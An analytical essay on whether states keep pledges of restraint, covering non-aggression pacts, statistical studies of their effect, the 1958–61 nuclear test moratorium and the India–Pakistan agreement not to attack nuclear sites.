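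Japanese observers could see the trains carrying Soviet troops east that summer. Many officers expected an attack, though often later than it came. The government was still asking Moscow to mediate an end to the war. On 8 August, three months after Germany's surrender, Molotov told the Japanese ambassador that the two countries would be at war from the next day. Within hours, about a million and a half Soviet soldiers entered Manchuria, where they faced a Japanese army that had sent many of its best units elsewhere.

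The notice of April 1945 gave Japan a clearer warning than Stalin had received in 1941, but Japan was by then too weak to use it. In both cases, one party was at its weakest when the other was no longer held back by a war elsewhere, or believed it could fight another war at the same time.

### Do pacts reduce fighting?

Two cases cannot show how well pacts usually work. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme (2010) studied 75 pacts between states that were able to fight each other. They theorise that a government that breaks a public promise loses standing with other states and perhaps with its own supporters, a penalty known as "audience costs". They find that pacts make militarised conflict less likely, but that this effect weakens over time.

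The fading may occur because an old promise carries less reputational weight, or because states sign when their interests happen to coincide and those interests later diverge. Józef Piłsudski, the Polish leader who made a ten-year non-aggression agreement with Germany in 1934, doubted that peace would last even five years. Lanoszka recounts that he compared Poland's pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union to sitting on two stools, and said that Poland needed to know which it would fall off first. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September.

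Long and his co-authors followed every pair of allied states between 1816 and 2001. The database they used counts treaties that promise only neutrality, consultation or non-aggression as alliances. Each continuous spell of alliance was one episode, which ended either when the alliance did or when both states used force against each other. Of the 3,695 episodes, 135 ended in fighting.

They gave each pair a score from 0 to 3 for how many of three promises its treaties contained:

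- not to use force against each other
- not to help each other's enemies
- not to interfere in each other's domestic affairs

The hazard rate is roughly the risk that a pair still at peace starts fighting in a given year. Each additional promise went with a 37 per cent lower hazard, and pairs with all three had a hazard 75 per cent lower than pairs with none. Sharing a border multiplied the hazard by almost seven. This fits the German–Soviet case, in which the signatories created a common border by dividing Poland.

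These are the most encouraging figures in the literature, but they are weaker evidence about bare pledges than they seem. Only 17 per cent of the alliances in the database contain a non-aggression commitment and nothing else, so many of the promises that Long and colleagues counted came in treaties that also required the parties to do things. The researchers compared allies only with other allies, not with states that had no treaty. Because an episode ends when the alliance does, a state that renounced its pact one year and attacked the next would be recorded as having kept the peace.

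Other researchers report less favourable results. Leeds and Mattes (2007) find that non-aggression pacts do not reduce conflict, while Sabrosky (1980) and Gibler and Vasquez (1998) associate them with more conflict.

### Who signs, and why it matters

Much of this disagreement could arise from selection even if pacts had no effect. States choose whether to sign, and those that do may already have been more peaceful, or more hostile, than the rest.

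In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of states, half are friendly, with a 2 per cent chance of fighting over a given period, and half are hostile, with a 20 per cent chance. A hundred pairs sign pacts, which have no effect on their chance of fighting.

| Who signs | Signers that fight | Non-signers that fight | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 friendly pairs, 20 hostile | 5.6% | 16.4% | Pacts cut conflict by two-thirds |
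| 50 friendly pairs, 50 hostile | 11% | 11% | Pacts do nothing |
| 20 friendly pairs, 80 hostile | 16.4% | 5.6% | Pacts nearly triple conflict |

A pact that has no effect can still produce any of the three findings in the literature, depending on which governments sign it. Researchers try to control for things that affect both signing and fighting, such as distance, power and past disputes. But a government's intentions often matter most, and they are very hard to measure.

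To address this problem, Long and his co-authors ran a second model that first estimates which pairs of states form an alliance. Non-aggression promises were still associated with fewer conflicts. However, the model corrects only for the decision to form an alliance, and they acknowledge that they could not correct for the choice of terms. If states that already intend to keep the peace are the ones that promise non-aggression, the promise will look effective in both models.

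Another of their results shows how strong selection effects might be. Allies that set up a permanent arbitration commission had more than three and a half times the hazard of war of those that did not. Arbitration is unlikely to cause wars, and the researchers suggest that states may create these commissions because they are desperate to contain tensions that then prove too strong. That is plausible, but if selection can distort the result for commissions this much, it can also make a promise look more helpful than it is.

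Lupu and Poast's theory in *Team of former rivals* (2016) centres on selection. They argue that states sign pacts when their rivalry is already over. The two governments know this, but outsiders do not, and might hold back trade, investment or military cooperation. The governments therefore use the pact to signal publicly that the rivalry has ended.

To test whether states that had recently ended rivalries were more likely to sign non-aggression pacts, researchers compared 137 pacts signed between 1900 and 2001 with 10,531 randomly sampled cases in which groups of states did not sign one. For each group, they measured the share of pairs of states that had ended a rivalry in the previous ten years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?*, the average was 3.7% for groups that signed and 0.7% for the others. In their statistical model, a group in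 which every pair had recently ended a rivalry was more than five times as likely to sign as a group in which none had.

The association seems real, but it accounts for few of the pacts. The measure averages 0.037 across 137 pacts, which gives a total of about five. Of these pacts, 123 were between two states, and for those the measure can only be 0 or 1. At most about five of the 123 can therefore have followed a recently ended rivalry. The other two-state pacts were signed by states whose rivalry had ended earlier, was still going on or had never existed.

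It is also unclear whether outsiders believe the signal. Williams (2025), in *Aid for Non-aggression*, examined 30 donor countries and about 150 aid recipients from 1991 onwards. Third countries traded more with the signatories of a non-aggression pledge, and foreign investors put more money into the recipient, but only to the extent that the donor also gave the recipient aid. Williams concludes that the pledge alone may come across as cheap talk. This suggests that some of the effect people attribute to the promise to refrain comes from a commitment to act, in this case by giving aid.

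### What counts as a pact

Lanoszka thinks the whole statistical literature has a more basic problem, because many of the treaties it covers are not non-aggression pacts. He also objects to classing pacts as alliances. States usually form an alliance against an outside threat, whereas they sign a pact to rule out fighting each other. If pacts counted as alliances, the one that North and South Korea signed in 1991 would make them allies.

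Only 29 of the 137 agreements in Lupu and Poast's data are called non-aggression pacts. Another fifteen are peace treaties or attempted ceasefires, such as the Camp David and Dayton accords, which belong in a different category because they were meant to end a conflict. At least six are too ambiguous to classify. Many are friendship treaties, through which newly independent states set up diplomatic relations and arranged trade or cultural exchanges. Of the 33 friendship treaties from 1991 or later, 25 involve a former Soviet republic. Belarus and Kazakhstan, for example, signed one, although they had been parts of the same country and had no recent rivalry to manage or end.

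Counting friendship treaties between states that had no quarrel could make pacts look more effective than they are, while counting peace treaties between recent enemies could make them look less effective. Lanoszka notes that Mattes and Vonnahme used a narrower set of treaties than Lupu and Poast, and that this may help explain why the two pairs reached different conclusions about what pacts are for.

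His second objection is historical. Of the 29 agreements named non-aggression pacts, 22 date from 1919–1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of these and Nazi Germany six, counting the 1939 pact in both totals. In 17 of the 22, at least one party was a state that had not existed before 1918. General theories about pacts therefore rest largely on evidence from one continent in one generation, and on two governments not known for good faith or for answering to an audience.

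Lanoszka attributes this pattern to the politics of the time. After the First World War, governments increasingly had to justify their conduct in terms of peace. Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted to overturn the post-war borders, but feared that their opponents would unite against them before they were ready to fight. Pacts made them look less threatening and helped keep their opponents divided. Their smaller neighbours signed because they had few reliable allies and wanted to gain time.

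He adds that the pacts are not independent observations, although the statistical methods assume they are. Poland renewed its pact with the Soviet Union shortly after reaching its agreement with Germany, to reassure Moscow. The data also leave out pacts that states discussed but never signed. Hungary's talks with Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia broke down partly because Hungary would not reaffirm the existing borders.

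The coding criticism is convincing. Even a cynical government might hesitate to break a public promise, so the historical argument does not by itself show that pacts fail to restrain the states that sign them. But the record of the two main users is poor. In 1939 and 1940 the Soviet Union invaded Poland and Finland and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, despite having signed pacts with all five. Germany invaded Denmark less than a year after signing a pact with it. If Lanoszka is right about motives, a state may sign a pact because it intends to attack later, so its signature is not evidence of peaceful intent.

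Smaller states could still benefit. Piłsudski does not seem to have been deceived by the German promise, and Poland got more than the five years he had doubted it would get. A pact that delays an attack helps a country that uses the time to prepare, though the other side can prepare too.

### Promises that leave the dispute unsettled

Treaties that settle the underlying dispute offer a comparison with bare pledges. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* reports Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones's study of 141 pairs of states that had at least one militarised conflict over territory between 1816 and 2001. Ninety-four of these pairs made a legal commitment to resolve the dispute, and in about two-thirds of cases no militarised conflict over that territory followed. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that a binding territorial agreement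 was associated with a roughly 70 per cent lower probability of further conflict.

States violated simple non-aggression pacts more often. Schultz and Jones take this as a sign that being a treaty does little by itself to make an agreement binding. If the embarrassment of breaking one's word kept the peace, it should protect both kinds of agreement.

Schultz and Jones consider three explanations for the better record of territorial treaties. The first is that such treaties divide the land according to the balance of power, so neither side expects to gain by fighting. Their results suggest this is only part of the answer. The second is that breaking the treaty would harm the state that broke it, but the record of the simple pacts counts against this. The third is that the treaty screens out states that still care strongly about the land. Signing away a claim to land is a real concession, so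 only a state that has largely stopped caring about it will sign. Schultz and Jones find their results consistent with screening but do not regard the matter as settled.

A non-aggression pact does little to screen out states that might later attack, because a signatory keeps its claim and remains tempted to pursue it. The Soviet Union did not give up its interest in southern Sakhalin when it signed with Japan in 1941, and it took the territory four years later. Rivals who promise only not to fight may therefore be the ones who care too much about their dispute to settle it. If so, some of the difference in record between these pacts and more ambitious agreements comes from the disputes, and would remain if the same states had signed something more ambitious.

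This is the most troubling statistical result for a pledge that only requires restraint. It suggests that leaving the dispute unresolved makes the pledge more likely to be broken, though how much more likely is hard to say without the violation rates for comparable disputes.

### How often states keep promises to act

There is a separate literature on whether allies honour their commitments when war breaks out. Most of these commitments are promises to act, usually to defend a partner.

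Early studies found that alliances were honoured only about a quarter of the time, but they counted whether allies joined each other's wars even where the treaty had not promised this. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, looked at what each treaty required and found that states had honoured about 75 per cent of the commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that their figure for defence alliances alone was 41 per cent. In the most recent estimate, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, put the rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. They attribute a lower rate for multilateral alliances after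 1945 to a small number of closely related cases.

Storm points out that all such figures cover only alliances tested by war. An alliance that deters every attack never enters the sample, so the weaker ones are probably over-represented.

None of these percentages measures the chance that a state will keep a promise to refrain. States are rarely called on to honour a defence commitment, and doing so means going to war, whereas a promise not to attack applies every day and on most days requires nothing. For the same reason, the 25 to 50 per cent of alliance commitments that states broke are not comparable with the roughly 4 per cent of episodes in Long and colleagues' data that ended in fighting, since most of those pairs had no particular reason to fight.

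The findings on when states break their word are more likely to carry over. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, reasons that alliances are burdensome to form, so states mostly form those they expect to honour. Violations should then come either from states that lose little by breaking their word or from changes since the signing. Her data for 1816–1944 support both predictions. Major powers and non-democracies broke more commitments, and changes in a state's power or policymaking process strongly predicted a breach.

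IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* presents later research that disputes the role of democracy, finding that reliability depends on the strategic situation and opportunities to renege rather than on domestic institutions. This research does not dispute the earlier finding about shifts in power, which fits both wartime pacts. Hitler decided to attack the Soviet Union within weeks of defeating France, and Stalin attacked Japan once Germany had surrendered. Both pacts were broken by the same governments that had signed them.

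## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

From November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test nuclear weapons. Each government declared that it would refrain from testing as long as the other side did, with no treaty or inspectors.

The moratorium had three parties but in substance two sides. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, describes Britain as a junior partner that was not principally responsible for the pledge's success or failure. Still, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept pressing Washington to prolong the pause. He had also asked for American weapon designs, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that President Eisenhower agreed to supply them so that Britain would take part.

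### Parallel declarations

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its nuclear tests, on 31 March 1958. It had just finished an intensive series, and the Americans were about to begin one. It reserved the right to resume testing if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. Eisenhower was angry about the timing. He went ahead with the American series and had more tests added to it in case a pause followed.

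That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a monitoring system could detect most tests. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to withhold tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

All three countries hurried to test before that date. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, tried to prevent the Soviet series. On a page of his memoirs reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), he recalls proposing that Soviet designers replace tests with calculations and laboratory models. The head of the bomb programme took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who rejected it. The Soviet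 Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Americans and British had stopped.

In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests had freed the United States from any obligation, but that it would continue to refrain from testing "for the time being". The moratorium lasted 34 months because he let the breach pass with a warning. Under the grim trigger strategy in a repeated game, where one breach ends cooperation for good, it would have lasted less than a week.

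The promises became looser as the talks dragged on:

| When | The United States | The Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1958 | No tests for a year, unless the Soviet Union tests | No tests if the United States and Britain also stop |
| August 1959 | No tests until the end of the year | No tests as long as the United States and Britain refrain |
| December 1959 – January 1960 | No tests without an announcement first | No tests unless Western nations resume |

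Eisenhower gave the last American position in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), saying that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates Khrushchev's reply to 3 January 1960.

France, which was not part of the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara that February. Khrushchev argued that French tests benefited the whole Western alliance. American officials answered that they had no control over France and were refusing to share weapons information with it. As in Tibet, a country outside the pledge gave one party a grievance and perhaps an excuse.

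The negotiators still came fairly close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests, and to suspend the small ones for a time. Their leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

### What each side wanted from new tests

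The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons in 1958, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected it to lead in nearly all weight classes by the end of that year. A halt to testing would preserve that lead, and McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed one. State Department analysts guessed at the time that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from building bombs without giving up much itself.

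The pledge therefore disadvantaged the Soviet Union more, and the disadvantage grew as its designers accumulated ideas they could not test. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), the American intelligence agencies listed warheads for shooting down missiles, lighter weapons and very large ones among the likely reasons for new Soviet tests. On 26 July 1961, Khrushchev told John McCloy, the American disarmament adviser, of strong pressure from designers who had many inventions waiting to be tested, according to the Soviet minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

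American laboratories pressed just as hard. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, and the Pentagon repeatedly asked to resume testing.

The crisis over West Berlin gave Khrushchev a different kind of reason to test. He was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city, and when Western governments refused to give way, he wanted to frighten them. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the choice was to capitulate or to demonstrate Soviet might. A test had to be conspicuous to serve that purpose, so better detection could not have deterred him from breaking the moratorium.

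By the summer of 1961, Kennedy and Khrushchev both expected the pause to end, and neither wanted the blame. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna in June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. In early August he told his advisers that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". American intelligence thought the Soviet leaders had waited for the United States to go first until July or August, when they gave up.

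### What instruments could detect

The experts at Geneva in 1958 proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They judged that it could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The governments never built it, and during the moratorium each relied on its own instruments, most of them outside the other's territory.

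Remote detection worked well for tests in the air. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere sends out pressure waves that travel thousands of kilometres, and it leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect downwind. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, three acoustic stations picked up the explosion. An American message preserved by ICAAD reported the place and time within twelve hours, though confirmation from debris would take at least three days. Nobody doubted that a test had taken place, although American analysts first estimated its yield at about 150 kilotons, whereas the Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 16.

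Underground explosions were much harder to identify because they shake the ground in a similar way to small earthquakes. The Geneva experts had based their estimates largely on a single underground shot. Further American tests in October 1958 suggested that the smallest explosion the system could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons, rather than five. American scientists also worked out that setting off a bomb in a very large cavity would weaken its signal so much that, in theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. The cavity for even a 10-kiloton test would have needed to be about a million cubic metres, and Khrushchev, a former miner, told McCloy that the scheme was practically impossible.

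The United States therefore asked for inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. One science adviser calculated that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion, far too many to visit. By 1960 the Americans were asking for about 20 inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering three. They disagreed partly because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Secrecy kept outside scientists from finding the error for several years.

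Christian Herter, the secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect inspection system because a cheater would still run a real risk of being caught. This reasoning is sound if the temptation to cheat is modest. But inspection also had a disadvantage for the Soviet Union that was unrelated to cheating. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country, and Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

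Intelligence analysts concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. American officials were still worried, and the director of central intelligence said that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck. A White House aide wrote in May that the military case for testing rested more on the growing risk of secret Soviet gains than on what the United States would gain. Fear of being cheated weakened American support for the pledge, even though nobody had evidence of cheating.

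The United States did not observe the moratorium scrupulously. McDonnell notes that in October 1959 Eisenhower secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. The declarations did not define what counted as a test, so it is unclear whether these experiments qualified. McDonnell thinks they violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

### Preparing to test while keeping the promise

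The moratorium banned only explosions, so each side could go on designing warheads, digging tunnels and installing instruments. Eisenhower said publicly in December 1959 that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

Preparation mattered because test series took a long time to organize. Time reported in 1958 that a full-scale American series took 18 months to prepare. The following year the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, set out his department's plans in a secret *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. He had ordered preparations for a small series in early 1960 and a large one overseas that summer. To keep to the summer date, the department would have had to commit $30–40 million by the end of October 1959. McElroy decided to wait for the outcome of the Geneva talks, and limited the work to modest underground preparations, updated plans and a few items with very long delivery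 times.

The Soviet Union went further, preparing its test sites for "many months" before it decided to resume, according to the American estimate of September 1961. Such work makes no pressure wave and releases no debris, so instruments built to detect explosions could not register it. The Americans had also stopped flying spy planes over the country after the U-2 affair. Even if they had seen all the preparations, they would have found no breach, since the promise allowed preparation and they were doing some of it themselves.

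According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev announced the decision to resume testing to his scientists at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, where only Sakharov openly objected. Sakharov's memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*, date their clash to 10 July. If that is right, Khrushchev had already decided when he met McCloy on 26 July. Yet he told McCloy that he had resisted the pressure to test "for the time being", and that the matter was "a question of the future". He also said that the Soviet Union was not conducting secret tests, which was probably true. He was still technically keeping his promise while his engineers prepared the largest series of tests yet.

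Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. This broke the promise Khrushchev had made in January 1960, unless French tests had released Moscow from it. On 5 September, after a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground tests. He wanted the first to be larger than the first Soviet test, but his officials could not arrange that in time, and the shot on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. Records held by ICAAD suggest that discussions of cabling in July and August did not lead to firm orders. American atmospheric tests did not begin until 25 April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful in history.

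The Americans detected the first Soviet test within hours, but they took two weeks to make a token response and nearly eight months to make a comparable one. Only better preparation could have made the response much faster.

American and British experts concluded in December 1961 that the United States still held the overall nuclear advantage, but that the Soviet Union might overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not resume testing in the atmosphere. A side that starts well ahead can withstand a surprise, but eight months of unanswered testing could have been much more serious between closer rivals.

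### The treaty of 1963

In January 1959 the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning atmospheric tests but not underground ones. Eisenhower made a similar offer to the Soviet Union that April, and Khrushchev called it deceptive. In July 1961 McCloy again proposed a partial ban, under which the two sides would ban the explosions they could already detect and add others as instruments improved. Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and Khrushchev rejected that as well.

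Khrushchev changed his mind about a partial ban after the Cuban missile crisis, when talks on a full ban had again stalled over inspections. On 2 July 1963 he called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Soviet, American and British governments signed a treaty on 5 August. Each government could check compliance with its own instruments, so the treaty did not provide for inspectors. It allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

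Having seen the Soviet Union resume testing in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only if the United States kept up its nuclear testing and improved its own means of monitoring. Until 1993, a programme called Safeguard C also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. Being able to resume quickly reduces what a rival can gain from a surprise breach, but the rival may also see the preparations as a sign of bad faith.

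All three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign, and between them exploded dozens more bombs there.

### Did visibility make the treaty last?

One explanation is that the governments finally limited the ban to tests they could detect. This accounts well for why they signed. They had argued about inspections for almost five years, and the 1963 treaty made inspections unnecessary by allowing underground tests. It also removed the suspicion of secret underground testing that had weakened American support for the moratorium.

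But visibility cannot be the whole reason the treaty lasted. The moratorium also covered atmospheric tests, which were just as visible, and the Soviet Union openly resumed them in 1961.

The rival explanation is that both sides had less need of such tests by 1963. They had exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, working through much of the backlog from the pause. In June 1963, before the treaty talks in Moscow, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Not everyone agreed that the need had passed, as the Joint Chiefs had called for an energetic test programme "in all environments" only two months earlier.

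The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty reduced the need for atmospheric tests because it let the laboratories keep testing underground. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, pointed out in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would allow the United States to do this without worrying about Soviet cheating. In 1959 the same terms would have favored the United States, since the Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground test until October 1961. That may be one reason Khrushchev refused them then.

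Narrowing the ban therefore made breaches visible and gave each side a lawful way to get most of what a breach would have brought. Visibility probably mattered more for reaching agreement, and the lawful alternative for keeping it. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine, which was a serious setback for anyone who had hoped to stop the arms race.

The later history of underground tests also suggests that verification was never the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. By 1962 American researchers had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than they had feared, and detection kept improving. The two powers still continued testing underground for almost thirty more years. They did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate then declined to ratify it.

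## India and Pakistan's pledge not to attack nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have kept their pledge not to attack each other's nuclear sites for more than thirty years, whereas the moratorium on nuclear tests lasted less than three. They have fought each other several times in that time and trust each other very little. They signed the pledge on 31 December 1988, during a summit in Islamabad between their prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, and it came into force in January 1991.

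### What the agreement says

The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, has three articles. Each party must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other country, and may not encourage or join such an action by anyone else. The definition of an installation or facility covers reactors, plants that make, enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, any other installation holding nuclear material, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. It makes no exception for military sites, although in 1988 neither country admitted to having a weapons programme.

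The agreement has no end date, inspectors or procedure for complaints. Apart from banning attacks, it requires each government only to give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear sites every 1 January and to report any changes.

Exchanging lists takes very little effort. Syed Akbaruddin, an Indian diplomat who took part in the late 1990s, told NDTV's *Explained* that it had seemed routine. But a government that means to keep the pledge has to know which sites not to attack. The exchange also lets each side show every year that it still considers itself bound. If one government failed to hand over its list, the other would have a warning before any attack, which a promise alone could not provide.

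Neither side can check whether the other's list is complete. In January 1992, days after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani sources as saying that India had left out important sites. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, argues that an omission would not break the agreement, because each party may choose what to list. That reading is generous, since the agreement requires each party to report "its nuclear installations and facilities". The ban on attack covers any nuclear site in the other country and does not mention the lists, but Mehmood still treats the status of unlisted sites as an open question and wants a joint commission to settle it.

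The lists are also imprecise, though some critics fear they could help an attacker plan a surprise strike. Mehmood examined the 1999 lists, the only ones publicly available, and found that they gave coordinates only to the nearest minute. He estimates that, with this and other deliberate vagueness, a site could be anywhere within a circle three to six kilometres in radius. For some sensitive sites, the two governments give the coordinates of a nearby town.

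### Fear of a strike on Kahuta

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and its leaders feared that India might attack the plant in the same way, perhaps with Israeli help. Between 1982 and 1985 they received several intelligence reports of such plans.

Pakistan responded at a meeting in Vienna in 1983, where its chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if India struck those near Islamabad. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) adds that Pakistan's new American F-16 fighters made India fear for its own sites. Each country could therefore threaten the other's nuclear plants before the two governments made their pledge.

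In December 1985 Gandhi and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their officials then held three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts about carrying out the treaty. India suspected that the contacts would lead to inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed, and Pakistan dropped the demand.

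The Reagan administration encouraged the agreement and hoped India and Pakistan would also agree not to make, test or transfer nuclear weapons. No such deal followed, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

### From 1990 to the air strikes of 2019

Two early scares tested the pledge. During a crisis over Kashmir in 1990, before the agreement was in force, Pakistan's foreign minister reportedly threatened nuclear installations in Mumbai. He denied it, and the Indian minister he supposedly threatened does not mention it in his memoirs. On 28 May 1998, just before its own nuclear tests, Pakistan told the Indian high commissioner that it had intelligence of a planned attack on its nuclear sites, and warned of the consequences. India replied that it stood by the agreement, and the American government concluded that an attack was unlikely. Pakistan was evidently unwilling to rely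 on the pledge alone.

In the Kargil war of 1999, Pakistani forces seized heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir. India drove them back in weeks of fighting but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, the two countries massed hundreds of thousands of troops along the border for most of 2002. Their diplomats still exchanged the lists of nuclear sites on 1 January 2002. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day and shot down an Indian jet.

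Mehmood finds no confirmed plan by either side to attack a nuclear site in any of these crises. He concedes that war plans are secret and that the record can show only that neither country has carried out such an attack with conventional weapons.

### The Kirana Hills in May 2025

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India began striking what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan. Over the next three days it also hit Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, which are widely believed to contain a store of nuclear warheads. The fighting stopped on 10 May, and claims soon spread on social media that India had hit the store and caused a radiation leak. One widely shared "memo" about the leak was labelled both confidential and for immediate release (Lead Stories, *Fact Check*, 2025).

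On 12 May, India's director general of air operations, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, denied the strike, saying "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there" (Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that on the information available to it there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan" (The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025)). This contradicted the rumour of a leak, but a weapon could have landed in the hills without causing one.

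An Indian weapon seems to have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills during Operation Sindoor. In July 2025 the imagery analyst Damien Symon published a satellite picture showing an impact there. Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) raised the possibility of a deliberate warning strike, but RNA Media reported Symon's view that the weapon had hit the side of a hill with nothing of value on it.

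ETV Bharat's *India Didn't Target Kirana Hills, Loitering Munition Might Have Hit A Hill* (2026) reports an explanation given in August 2026 by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting. India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle in search of a target, to find radars around Sargodha. They can fly for about two hours and come down wherever they are if they find nothing. Chauhan said that one "must have come and hit one of those hills", about ten kilometres from Sargodha.

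If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. This wording makes the pledge less likely to collapse over an accident, but someone who attacked a nuclear site deliberately could also claim to have been aiming at something else. The wording might even permit a warning shot at an empty hillside.

The episode also suggests that an incomplete list can leave a nuclear site at risk. When asked about the Kirana Hills, Bharti thanked the reporter for telling him that they housed a nuclear installation and said, "We did not know about it." He may have been joking. But if Pakistan does keep warheads there and has left the site off its list, the list could not have helped India keep its drones away.

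### What happened to other agreements

India and Pakistan exchanged lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year running, according to News On Air's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The exchange took place during what The Tribune's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* called a "deep freeze" in relations, although other agreements between the two countries have fared worse.

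| Agreement | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | No attacks on nuclear sites; a yearly list | In force, with no established breach |
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | Sharing of rivers, limits on dams | India has held it "in abeyance" since April 2025 |
| Agreement on military exercises, 1991 | Advance notice of exercises; warships to stay three nautical miles apart | India accuses Pakistan of a breach |

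The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gives up support for cross-border terrorism. A court of arbitration in The Hague ruled on 31 August 2026 that India could not suspend the treaty on its own, but India does not recognise the ruling (Khan, *The river in between*, 2026). In November the chairman of Pakistan's senate said his country would treat any attempt to block or divert its share of the water as an act of war (Arab News, *Pakistan won't allow water to be used as 'instrument of geopolitical pressure'*, 2026).

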